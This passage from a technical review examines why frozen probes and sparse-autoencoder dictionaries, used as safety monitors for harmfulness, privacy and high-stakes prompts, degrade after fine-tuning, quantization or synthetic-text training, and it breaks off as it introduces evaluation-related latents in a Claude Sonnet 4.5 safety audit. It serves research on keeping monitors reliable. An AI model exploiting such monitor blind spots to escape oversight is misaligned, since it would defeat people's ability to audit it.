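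| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all forms | 840 | -0.002 to -0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | -0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | -0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | -0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast is large, but many of the cells in the grid are not independent evidence. The merged models contain the same corrections as the unmerged ones, and the five probes per combination are near-copies of each other. All the fine-tuning results in the grid come from four corrections to each of two models. However, Duan retrained the safety correction with three seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024.

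Probes for private data had a large drop in AUC in 57% of cells, against 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the XSTest contrast. The XSTest result fits Tsatsos's finding that frozen probes lost hardly any AUC on the same prompts. Part of the spread comes from the criterion, a drop of 0.05. For the median privacy probe, which starts at an AUC of 0.85, that is a loss of about a fifth of its $d'$, but for the median XSTest probe, which starts at 0.99, it is more than a third. The typical loss in $d'$ was still much larger for privacy, roughly 30% against 8% for XSTest.

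Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to test whether the drops reflected lost information. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, so most of the typical drop came from a mismatch between the old probes and the updated activations. However, the median is little guide to the worst cells, and 42 is a small sample of the 768 cells with large drops.

The alignment test covered 216 cells. Duan fitted one map for each model, update and layer, using prompts absent from the probes' data, and used that map for all four properties. In 105 cells the probe hadn't deteriorated enough to need repair, and alignment repaired the other 111. A cell counted as repaired if alignment recovered at least half of the lost AUC or raised it above 0.70. This standard is lenient, so the recovered AUCs are more informative than the count. For privacy, the frozen probes had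 lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and alignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original models. For harmfulness, the aligned probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above the original 0.951.

Duan used two controls to test whether the pairing of activations matters. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation, and the other fitted the map to pairs shuffled so that each new activation had the wrong partner. Both made the probes much worse than leaving the activations alone, which rules out the possibility that any map would have helped. However, a least-squares map fitted to shuffled pairs is easy to beat, since there is no relation between the partners to learn. Duan doesn't specify whether the maps were rotations or general linear maps, so we can't tell from the result what kind of movement they undid.

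Duan also reports that no cell needed its scores recalibrated. This result was almost guaranteed, because Duan judged the repairs by AUC, which ordinary recalibration can't change. It remains unknown whether the aligned probes would have worked at their old thresholds, which was the main problem in Shire and Kim's experiments.

### Drift and erasure in the same study

Dingeto fitted probes to a network during training and found that their performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, a much steeper decline than in Duan's fine-tuned models. An affine map fitted on unlabelled pairs restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone (the Procrustes map) undid only about half of the drift. Full recovery also required a non-rotational change confined to between about 16 and 64 dimensions. A researcher who tried only the Procrustes map might have concluded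 that half the information was lost.

The same work contains cases where new probes fail too. In one, Dingeto trained a network to move its activations closer to reconstructions of them made from text descriptions. The reconstructions left out details, and the activations lost those details too. New probes lost accuracy at every strength of this training Dingeto tried, while the network's ability to predict text did not change.

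The clearest figures come from Pythia-160M, which Dingeto first trained with extra linear heads that kept 64 chosen words decodable, then trained on ordinary language modelling without the heads. Ridge probes, fitted afresh at each checkpoint, detected the more frequent half of these words with an AUC of 0.983 at the start of the second stage, 0.827 after 250 steps and 0.789 after 2,000. In a model that had never had the heads, the AUC stayed near 0.77. The decline was specific to the chosen words, since the AUC for words the heads had never covered stayed near 0.80 in the first model. Because each checkpoint had its own probes, the decline can't be explained by a mismatch between old probes and changed representations. The network lost linear readability, but a nonlinear probe might have found more information about the words.

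### Results that depend on the position in the text

The token at which researchers record activations can determine the answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using German texts written by a person or an AI. At each layer, Laubrock trained a probe on each version and tested it on the other. Laubrock standardised each version's activations with its own mean and spread, which removes shifts and simple rescaling, and measured the loss in $d'$, computed from the AUC with the formula in the worked example. A fall in $d'$ from 3 to 2 corresponds to a fall in AUC from 0.98 to 0.92.

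The probes lost at most 0.15 at any depth when averaged over the tokens of the text and across models. At the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, they lost between 0.7 and 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. The same pair of checkpoints can therefore look almost unchanged or heavily reorganised, depending on which tokens are measured.

The good result at the text tokens may hide some losses, because 89% of the probe scores there on the textbook summaries and 67% on the newspaper texts had already reached the highest $d'$ that the sample size allowed. A probe at that limit can get worse without its score falling. The short chat messages were harder, which makes them a better test, and the largest loss on them was still only 0.16.

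Laubrock also trained new probes at the last token. In four of the six model families, these probes did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, $d'$ fell by 0.90 on the textbook summaries. The information at that position had both moved and become harder to read, and detecting this required both kinds of probe. Duan also recorded activations at the last token, so the high share of failing probes may not hold for the rest of the prompt. Similarly, a map fitted at one token position may not work at another.

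Sometimes the movement has a trivial cause. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe on a model's activations under one prompt and then applied it under adapted versions of that prompt. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.77 and 0.83 under the original prompt and between 0.16 and 0.73 under the adapted ones. But padding of the same length impaired the probe similarly, so a large part of the drop may have had nothing to do with what the adaptation taught the model.

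*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the new-probe test to new inputs rather than new checkpoints, in models that control robots from images and instructions. It compares a probe trained and tested on familiar scenes, the same probe tested on altered scenes (the transferred probe), and a new probe trained for the altered scenes. For one target, the transferred probe performed worst of the three in 96.6% of cases. The new probes recovered some of the lost performance but did not match the original probe on familiar scenes, which suggests that the information had moved and had also become somewhat harder to read.

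### Comparing inputs with anchors

One can also avoid fitting a map by describing activations in terms that a rotation doesn't affect. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a few hundred inputs as anchors, $a_1$ to $a_k$, and replace each activation $h(x)$ with its angles to the anchors' activations:

$$r(x) = \big[\theta(h(x),h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \theta(h(x),h(a_k))\big], \qquad \theta(u,v)=\arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

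The probe then takes these $k$ angles as input. If the anchors have also gone through the new checkpoint, the angles stay the same when the whole space rotates about the origin or expands uniformly, but they change when it shifts.

Bakker and Louizos mainly use this to move probes between unrelated models, even ones whose activations differ in length. They also tested it on updates like Duan's by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on examples of refusals. Standard probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) in the smaller model and 5 to 8 in the larger. Probes that used angles computed from six layers at once lost about 3 to 4 points in the smaller model and at most 1.2 in the larger.

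The advantage of the six-layer angle probes may come largely from combining layers, which the standard probes in the comparison didn't do. The details don't fit the more obvious explanation that the angles cancel a rotation. That would require running the anchors through the updated model, but those results used anchor activations from the original model. When Bakker and Louizos did run the anchors through the updated model, the six-layer probes did no better overall, and after fine-tuning on 512 examples the losses in the smaller model grew from about 3.5 points to about 6. With the original anchors, angles from a single layer gave little or no protection, and in the larger model those probes usually lost more than the standard ones.

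Here too, a probe's failure to transfer is not evidence that the information was lost. Bakker and Louizos used probes to predict from the first tokens of a solution whether it would be correct. Probes transferred to GPT-OSS-20B had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.53, while probes trained on that model reached nearly 0.79.

### Objections to the two tests

A new probe may learn the task from the labels instead of finding something the network had computed. Duan fitted linear probes to at most 700 examples, each represented by 3,584 numbers from Qwen2.5-7B. When each example has more numbers than there are examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling of its training data, including a random one. So only the score on held-out inputs is useful evidence, and even that may come from superficial cues.

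Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only do well by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and found that flexible probes often had low selectivity. Shuffling the labels is a weaker check, because a probe can't apply what it memorised about shuffled examples to new ones.

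With shuffled labels, Laubrock's probes fell to chance, as they should. But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs separated the short chats with a $d'$ of 1.73, against a median of 1.35 for the probes. A probe on the averaged input embeddings, before the network had processed anything, reached 1.48. New probes would therefore succeed on almost any checkpoint that preserves the words, even if training had destroyed other information. Running the same baselines alongside each new probe at least shows when the words alone could explain its success.

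Another safeguard is to train the probe without examples of the content that may have been lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses sequences generated by known rules and fine-tunes models on data that omits some of those rules. The probe learns to identify a symbol from examples of the remaining rules and is then tested on cases where a deleted rule produced the symbol. The probe therefore can't relearn the deleted rules from its own labels.

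Alignment maps can overfit even more easily than probes. For activations of 3,584 numbers, an affine map has about 12.8 million adjustable values and a rotation about 6.4 million. With fewer than 3,585 pairs and no penalty, an affine map can usually reproduce its training pairs exactly and still be useless on other inputs. Using separate prompts for fitting and testing, as Duan did, exposes this failure, but it doesn't reveal whether a map predicts the old score from something correlated with the property, such as prompt length. A check for that would be to fit another map from simple word counts to the old activations. If the old probe works as well on that map's output as on the new checkpoint's aligned activations, its success on the new checkpoint is weak evidence that the network still represents the property.

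Even with a good map, alignment removes the movement that a study of training may want to measure. Training new probes can hide it too. Laubrock studied negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes trained on such statements separated true from false perfectly in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, and again after supervised fine-tuning. But in the base models, a probe trained on affirmative statements from the same checkpoint ranked the negated ones the wrong way round, with a $d'$ of -1.28 in OLMo 2 and -1.43 in Apertus, as if it tracked whether the city and the country belonged together and ignored the "not". After fine-tuning, the values were +0.69 and +3.05. The relation between the two kinds of statement had changed, and probes refitted to the negated ones alone could not have detected this. Researchers who align or refit should therefore also report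 the change they remove, for instance the angle of the rotation and how far the map departs from a pure rotation.

Finally, neither test shows that the network uses the information the probe detects. On the negated statements, the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a $d'$ of only 0.80. The Apertus base model's answers had a $d'$ of -0.88, so it tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, the values were 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 (the test's maximum) for Apertus. The new probes scored perfectly both before and after fine-tuning, so their scores did not reflect this change.

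## Why a frozen sparse dictionary loses accuracy on other checkpoints

A frozen linear probe's output doesn't change when representations move at right angles to its single direction. A sparse dictionary has thousands of encoder directions, so almost any movement changes the input to some of its latents. Latents also have thresholds, so a small change in input can switch one on or off.

### From moved activations to a worse reconstruction

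In a ReLU dictionary, latent $i$ fires when its input $a_i = w_i\cdot x + b_i$ is above zero, where $w_i$ is its row in the encoder matrix. In JumpReLU, a common variant, each latent has its own learned threshold and outputs $a_i$ when $a_i$ is above that threshold, and zero otherwise. When the activations change between checkpoints, $a_i$ changes as a probe's score does, but the threshold stays fixed.

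Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents and the input to each is normally distributed, with a mean three standard deviations below the threshold. Each latent then fires 0.135% of the time, which makes L0 about 22. If the mean activation shifts so that the inputs to half the latents rise by half a standard deviation and the inputs to the other half fall by the same amount, L0 rises to 53. The latents whose inputs rose fire 4.6 times as often, while the others already fired so rarely that their decline removes few activations. If the means stay the same but the standard deviations grow by 20%, L0 reaches 102. If they shrink by 20%, it falls below 2. Real inputs are not Gaussian, so only the direction of these changes applies to them. Gupte and colleagues derive for a simple model that a latent with a fixed threshold fires more often as the variance of its input grows, even if no direction has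 rotated.

A frozen dictionary can also miss a feature, or reconstruct only part of it, when training rotates the feature. For example, a latent might have a threshold of 0.9 and point exactly along a feature before training turns that feature by 30 degrees. An occurrence of strength 1 then gives the latent an input of only 0.87, so the latent stays off. An occurrence of strength 2 still switches it on, with an input of 1.73, but a component of length 1 now lies at right angles to the latent's direction. If another latent points roughly that way, it may fire too, and the dictionary then uses two latents instead of one. If none does, the component becomes part of the residual $x-\hat{x}$, which the reconstruction leaves out. A plot of the first latent over training would show the feature weakening, although only its direction has changed. If the second latent fires, its label, which describes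 some other feature, would seem to apply to new inputs.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, these failures usually lower explained variance and change L0, most often upwards. In a TopK dictionary they don't change L0, because each newly active latent replaces another, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out. Most of the active latents can change while L0 stays at $k$. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch during training but normally uses a fixed threshold afterwards, so its L0 can still change.

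A small change in a model's activations can produce a much larger change in the dictionary's latents. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on four tasks and ran a frozen JumpReLU dictionary on the same held-out examples throughout. After 2,000 training examples of logical inference, the layer 22 activations from before and after fine-tuning had an average cosine of 0.960, while the corresponding latent vectors had a cosine of 0.557. At layer 7, the two values were 0.996 and 0.874.

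Chopra describes this as a divergence hidden in the raw activations. Geometry may explain part of it. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common component of length 10 and an orthogonal, input-dependent component of length 3. If fine-tuning leaves the common component unchanged, the cosine between old and new activations can be 0.96 even when the cosine between their input-dependent components is only 0.52. A dictionary's biases can largely cancel the common component, so its latents mostly reflect the input-dependent one.

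A change in a frozen dictionary's latents shows that the activations changed, but not necessarily that the features named in the latents' labels did. Chopra treats any such change as a genuine change in the representation because the dictionary's weights are frozen. However, Chopra fitted no dictionary to the fine-tuned models, so the study can't show whether a feature became more active or rotated towards a different latent.

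### The mismatch penalty in a linear autoencoder

Gupte and colleagues isolate the cost of rotation in a model simple enough to solve exactly. They replace the sparse dictionary with a linear autoencoder, which has $k$ directions at right angles to each other and no thresholds. If these directions are the columns of $W$, the reconstruction of an activation $h$ is $Ph$, where $P = WW^\top$ projects onto the subspace they span. For activations with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the expected error is

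$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-Ph\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big[(I-P)\Sigma\big].$$

This is smallest when $P$ projects onto the $k$ directions in which the activations vary most, the leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. Let $P_0$ be the best projection at the reference checkpoint and $P_t$ the best one at checkpoint $t$, where the covariance is $\Sigma_t$. Keeping the old projection costs

$$S = \mathrm{tr}\big[(I-P_0)\Sigma_t\big]-\mathrm{tr}\big[(I-P_t)\Sigma_t\big] = \mathrm{tr}\big[(P_t-P_0)\Sigma_t\big] \ge 0.$$

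Gupte and colleagues call $S$ the staleness penalty. With squared error as the reading, it is the mismatch for an ideally refitted reader.

Take activations in two dimensions, with variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and a dictionary with a single direction. The best choice is the first axis, which explains 4 of the 5 units of variance, or 80%. Now rotate all activations by 30 degrees. The variance along the old direction becomes

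$$4\cos^2 30^\circ + 1\cdot\sin^2 30^\circ = 3.25,$$

so the frozen dictionary explains only 65%. The data are as compressible as before, since a dictionary along the rotated axis would again explain 80%. The penalty is $4-3.25=0.75$, exactly the 15 points of lost explained variance.

With more dimensions, the cost also depends on which directions rotate into which. Write $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$ for the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_t$, and $\|\sin\Theta\|_F^2$ for the sum of the squared sines of the angles between the old subspace and the best new one. The bounds are

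$$(\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})\,\|\sin\Theta\|_F^2 \;\le\; S \;\le\; (\lambda_1-\lambda_d)\,\|\sin\Theta\|_F^2.$$

To see why, let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_t$ and let $a_i = u_i^\top P_0u_i$, the share of $u_i$ that the old subspace still covers. Then

$$S=\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i(1-a_i)-\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i a_i.$$

The first sum is the variance that the old subspace misses along the $k$ best directions, and the second is the variance it captures along the others. The shares $a_i$ add up to $k$, so the total share missing from the best directions equals the total share on the others, and both equal $\|\sin\Theta\|_F^2$. Each unit of share moved from the best directions to the others reduces the captured variance by at least the difference between the smallest variance among the best directions and the largest among the others, and by at most the difference between the largest and smallest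 variances overall.

A dictionary with two directions in three dimensions can reach both bounds. If the variances are 9, 4 and 1, the dictionary initially captures 13 of the 14 units of variance, or 92.9%. The loss from a 30-degree rotation then has three possible values.

| Axes that rotate into each other | Penalty $S$ | Explained variance of the frozen dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 92.9% |
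| Second and third | 0.75 | 87.5% |
| First and third | 2 | 78.6% |

In the first row, the latents' directions no longer match the main axes of the data, but the subspace is the same, so the reconstruction is just as accurate.

For small rotations, the loss in explained variance grows with the square of the angle. In the two-dimensional example, a 5-degree rotation lowers explained variance by half a point, and a 10-degree rotation lowers it by 1.8 points. A frozen dictionary can therefore fit neighbouring checkpoints well and still do badly on distant ones.

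Explained variance can also fall without any mismatch. If training adds 5 units of variance in every direction of the two-dimensional example, the old direction explains 9 of 15 units, or 60%, and no other single direction would do better. By contrast, $S$ leaves out part of the mismatch in a real dictionary, because the derivation assumes the activations always have mean zero. A frozen SAE keeps the old mean in its decoder bias. If the mean moves by $\Delta\mu$, this adds $\|(I-P_0)\Delta\mu\|^2$ to the error. After the 30-degree rotation, a shift of one unit perpendicular to the old direction lowers explained variance from 65% to 45%, and a shift of three units lowers it to -115%. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than using the mean activation every time.

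### Five generations of training on synthetic text

Gupte and colleagues trained five generations of models on text generated by their predecessors, starting from Pythia-160M and from Gemma-2-2B, Google's open two-billion-parameter model. Each generation made one pass over about 5.1 million tokens. A control started from the same checkpoint and trained for the same number of steps, but on fresh real text from the Pile, the dataset EleutherAI used to pretrain Pythia.

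The synthetic text clearly damaged the models. By the fifth generation, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on real text was 2.13 times the control's in Pythia and 1.46 times in Gemma.

For Pythia, the researchers used one layer and five dictionaries of different widths and designs. For Gemma they used JumpReLU dictionaries with 16,384 latents at an early, a middle and a late layer. They applied each one frozen, then fine-tuned separate copies on every generation of both lineages. Their results are always gaps between the synthetic lineage and the control of the same generation. In the linear model, the gap with frozen dictionaries minus the gap with refitted ones is exactly

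$$S_{\text{synthetic}}-S_{\text{real}}.$$

In Pythia, the gaps in squared error, explained variance and L0 grew with each generation for all five frozen dictionaries, and grew most for the widest. Fine-tuning the dictionaries removed most of the gaps in reconstruction and much of the gap in L0. In Gemma, the early layer stayed largely stable, the middle layer developed a moderate gap, and the late layer developed a large and growing one. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the reconstruction gaps here too, which suggests that most of the frozen dictionaries' extra error came from a mismatch with the checkpoints they were applied to.

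Subtracting the control isolates the effect of synthetic text, but it also removes some of the mismatch between the frozen dictionary and the later checkpoint. Pythia's control lineage also changed, and its perplexity rose from 23.2 to about 30. Judging whether the dictionary still suits a later checkpoint therefore requires $S_{\text{synthetic}}$ itself, which is at least as large as the difference.

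Gupte and colleagues then tested whether single latents were still informative. They used 35 classification tasks, such as recognising a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news story. For each task, they trained probes on only the one, two or five latents whose mean activation differed most between the classes, and another probe on all the latents.

In Pythia, probes on a few latents fell further behind the control with each generation, and fine-tuning the dictionary did not close the gap. Single-latent probes did worst. Probes on all latents showed little or no gap, whether the dictionary was frozen or fine-tuned. In Gemma with a frozen dictionary, only the middle layer had a clear, lasting gap, and fine-tuning removed much of it.

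In two further tests, the researchers switched latents off. For the first, they trained a probe for profession on data in which profession and gender always coincided, then switched off the latents most closely tied to gender to see whether the probe became more accurate on balanced data. The synthetic lineages usually did worse on this test, and fine-tuning did not reliably help. The second test measured whether switching off the latents for one class hurt the probe for that class without hurting the probes for other classes. It showed no consistent gap in either model.

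### Why reconstruction can recover when single latents do not

A change of basis shows how both results for Pythia can be true. Replace the decoder $W$ of a linear autoencoder with $W'=WQ$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix. Then

$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

so every reconstruction stays the same. The latents, however, change from $z$ to $Q^\top z$. A probe on all of them can undo this, as it can any rotation, but a probe on one or two cannot.

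Suppose one latent separates two classes with a $d'$ of 4, while the other latents contain only noise of the same variance. With its threshold halfway between the classes, a probe on that latent is right 98% of the time. If a change of basis then spreads the difference evenly over 16 latents, each has a $d'$ of 1, and a probe on any one of them is right only 69% of the time. A probe on five of them is right 87% of the time, and a probe on all 16 is right 98% of the time again.

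Gupte and colleagues say that this argument shows only what could happen. A sparse dictionary can't rotate its latents freely, because ReLU discards negative values and spreading a feature over 16 latents would raise L0. In Pythia, fine-tuning brought L0 closer to the control's, which is evidence against a simple rotation. Feature splitting would fit this result better. If four narrow latents each fire on a quarter of the examples that one latent used to cover, L0 and the reconstruction can stay the same, but a probe on the best single latent will miss three quarters of the positives.

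Self-consumption may have made the information less concentrated, as the researchers concluded, but the fine-tuned dictionaries may also have had too little training. They all started from the original dictionary, and the researchers neither report the number of fine-tuning tokens nor trained a new SAE from scratch for comparison. Many sets of latents reconstruct the activations about equally well, so the reconstruction error may recover long before individual latents match the new features. The control's dictionaries were fine-tuned in the same way but needed to change less. One could test this explanation by fine-tuning until the single-latent probes stop improving, or by training new SAEs on the fifth generation of both lineages. Starting each generation's dictionary from the previous generation's would also leave less to learn at each step.

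Each lineage also had only one training run. The error bars come from repeating the SAE fine-tuning, so they don't include variation between training runs of the language model. The agreement among Pythia's five dictionaries doesn't measure that variation either, since all five use the same layer of the same two lineages. The five generations also aren't independent, because each one started from the previous one.

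The claim that the information persisted depends on the probes that use all the latents, and some of their tasks may be too easy to test that claim. As with Laubrock's short chats, the words alone may be enough to identify the language of a text or the topic of a news story.

Other work also finds that good reconstruction is weak evidence of useful latents. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on base models with SAEs trained on fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models' SAEs had much lower L0 and reconstruction error on average, but the base models' SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text. Because the language models also differed, the gap in detection may not come from the latents.

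*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removes that ambiguity by keeping part of an SAE, such as its decoder, at random values while the rest trains. Explained variance was 12% to 13% lower than with full training, but the accuracy of probes on one or five latents was 2% to 5% lower for the best of these partly random SAEs. In the Pythia result, a loss of a few points in single-latent accuracy could therefore be as large as the whole benefit of training the dictionary fully.

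### From a base model to its chat model

The most common use of a frozen dictionary is on the chat version of the model it came from. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of three base models and of their chat versions, then exchanged them. They measured the loss recovered, which compares the language model's loss under three conditions: with its own activations ($L_{\text{clean}}$), with the SAE's reconstructions in their place ($L_{\text{SAE}}$), and with zeros in their place ($L_{\text{zero}}$):

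$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The table gives their results for the chat models on ordinary text, with a native SAE (one trained on the chat model itself) for comparison.

| Chat model | SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Base | 126 | 60.9% | 98.85% |
| | Native | 101 | 69.2% | 99.01% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat | Base | 18 | 59.2% | 97.64% |
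| | Native | 27 | 76.1% | 95.75% |
| Gemma v1 2B, instruction-tuned | Base | 219 | -1,499% | 25.32% |
| | Native | 60 | 79.1% | 99.40% |

On Mistral the two SAEs score almost equally on loss recovered, but both scores are inflated because the measure's baseline replaces the activations with zeros. This raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so nearly any reconstruction does well by comparison. Kissane and colleagues themselves call this baseline very unrealistic. The mismatch is clearer on the other measures, where the base SAE used a quarter more latents and explained eight percentage points less of the variance.

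For Qwen, by contrast, the base SAE had a lower L0 than the native one, so L0 does not always rise. The base SAE also preserved the model's predictions better, even though it explained less of the variance. The variance that a frozen dictionary misses may matter little for predicting the next token. With the later Gemma 2 models, base SAEs raised the chat models' loss almost as little as native SAEs did, though they left more variance unexplained. *Gemma Scope* (2024) suggests that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds some chat-specific ones, which the old dictionary lacks but which have little effect on next-token prediction.

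The failure on Gemma v1 seems to come from the size of the update, since Kissane and colleagues report that the weights of its base and chat versions were unusually far apart. Gemma 2 did not have this problem. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), an SAE trained on the base Gemma-2-2B model added 0.863 to that model's loss and 0.886 to the chat version's loss.

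The figures in the table exclude a few activations with much larger norms than the rest, most of them at the beginning-of-text token or at line breaks. These make up only about 0.2% of Mistral-7B Instruct's activations, but including them lowers the base SAE's explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2%. For Qwen, it falls to -160%. Someone who looks only at the average could therefore mistake a poor fit on a few tokens for a change in the whole representation.

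Fine-tuning fixed these cases with little data. After 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, Mistral's base SAE explained 65.4% of the variance with the long activations included, compared with 69.4% for the native SAE after 800 million tokens. Kissane and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned SAE's latents were as interpretable as the native SAE's, and the Pythia result suggests that good reconstruction does not guarantee that they are.

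### How much of the loss comes from the network

Base and chat models usually process different kinds of text, and a dictionary can fit chat text badly even when the network hasn't changed. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the text from the effect of the changed network in six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK dictionaries on the base models' activations on web text, with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active at a time. Switching to chat text while keeping the base model raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model as well added another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from the text. The dictionaries did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models and chat text. Those SAEs had only a quarter as many training tokens, so the difference might have been larger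 with equal training. On Qwen2.5, hardly anything changed, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in its pretraining data.

How much accuracy a frozen dictionary loses also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, which generates text by filling in masked words over several steps. At five of the six layers tested, dictionaries trained on the base version worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version as its native ones. There was a clear difference in loss only at the deepest layer. This fits the pattern in Gemma-2-2B and in Chopra's experiment, where frozen dictionaries also did worst in the late layers. Results from the middle of a network, such as Kissane and colleagues', may therefore overstate how well frozen dictionaries work in its last layers.

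The mismatch can also be small. In *SAEPO* (2026), a dictionary trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, using web text, stayed frozen while the model was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. On the same texts, 94.3% to 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequent latents before training were still among the 1,000 most frequent afterwards. This suggests that the dictionary's overall activity changed little, though a latent can fire as often as before but on different tokens.

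Galichin and colleagues ran identical web text through both models of each pair and picked out the tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the latents active in both models made up 10% to 50% of those active in either. Since each model had 100 active latents per token (L0 = 100), the two shared only about 18 to 67.

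Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate and needs few new ones. They argue that a dictionary that no longer suited the chat model would reconstruct its activations badly, and theirs reconstructed them fairly well. On the selected tokens, however, the squared error was still 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so a good part of the difference remained unexplained. Rotated features could also produce the same pattern, because a dictionary with 65,536 directions can approximate many vectors by combining latents that originally represented something else. The researchers also trained SAEs on the chat models, but they only compared reconstruction errors and did not check whether the new SAEs' latents pointed in the same directions as the old ones.

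## What a dictionary fitted at one end of training can miss

A frozen dictionary is usually trained on the first or last checkpoint studied. It learns a latent for a feature only if the feature occurs often enough at that checkpoint for the latent to lower the reconstruction error. A dictionary trained on the last checkpoint therefore has no latents for features that disappeared before it, and one trained on the first has none for features that arose later. Measuring how often features appear or disappear requires a dictionary at every checkpoint, but what a single dictionary does with a feature it lacks follows from simple geometry.

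### Where a missing feature goes

If a latent's encoder direction has length one, a missing feature of strength 1 adds the cosine of the angle between the two directions to the latent's input. Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 latents pointing in random directions in a space of 1,152 dimensions, the width of Gemma 3 1B. The closest latent would typically have a cosine of about 0.12 with the missing feature. With a threshold of 0.7, the feature would need a strength of about 6 to switch on that latent by itself. Weaker occurrences would mostly end up in the residual, although they could still switch on a latent that was already close to its threshold.

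The latents of a real dictionary don't point in random directions, and networks probably build many new features out of old ones. Suppose a new feature lies 40 degrees from a latent labeled "fraud". The feature gives this latent an input of 0.77, so the latent fires and the dictionary reconstructs 59% of the feature's squared length. A plot of this latent over training then makes it look as if the network represents fraud more and more often, when it has learned a different feature.

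Explained variance is too coarse to show that a dictionary has missed a rare feature. If a feature occurs on one token in a thousand and accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens, a dictionary that misses it completely loses only 0.005 percentage points of explained variance.

### False emergence and false disappearance

A frozen dictionary can also give the wrong history for a feature that was present throughout training. Suppose a feature has strength 1 at seven checkpoints, while its direction turns 15 degrees between consecutive checkpoints, 90 degrees in all. The final dictionary has a latent exactly along the feature's last direction, and the first dictionary has one along its original direction. Both latents have a threshold of 0.7.

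| Checkpoint | Angle to final direction | Input to final dictionary's latent | Reading of final dictionary's latent | Reading of first dictionary's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 75° | 0.26 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 60° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | 15° | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 7 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The feature appears to emerge suddenly at checkpoint 4 when measured with the final dictionary, but to weaken and then vanish after checkpoint 4 when measured with the first. A latent refitted at each checkpoint would read 1 throughout, so both trends come entirely from the mismatch between a fixed dictionary and the representations at other checkpoints.

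The threshold turns a gradual rotation into a jump and determines when the feature seems to emerge. With a threshold of 0.4, the final latent would first fire at checkpoint 3, and with 0.9, at checkpoint 6. Occurrences twice as strong would cross the original threshold at checkpoint 3, so an average over weak and strong occurrences rises in steps that look like gradual learning. A dictionary can also make a feature seem to appear and then disappear. If a latent for some other feature points halfway between the two directions and has a threshold of 0.9, it fires only at checkpoints 3, 4 and 5.

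Latents fit best at the checkpoint they come from, and their readings fall as features rotate away from the directions they had there. A dictionary from the end of training is therefore biased towards showing growth, and one from the start towards showing decline. A trend against this bias is stronger evidence than one that follows it. If a latent from the first checkpoint becomes more active later, rotation of its own feature can't be the reason, though a wider spread of activations or a new feature close to the latent could be.

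### Evaluation-related latents in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The choice of checkpoint matters for a safety audit in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It then used the SAE to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model, ranking the latents by how much their average activation had changed on various sets of text.

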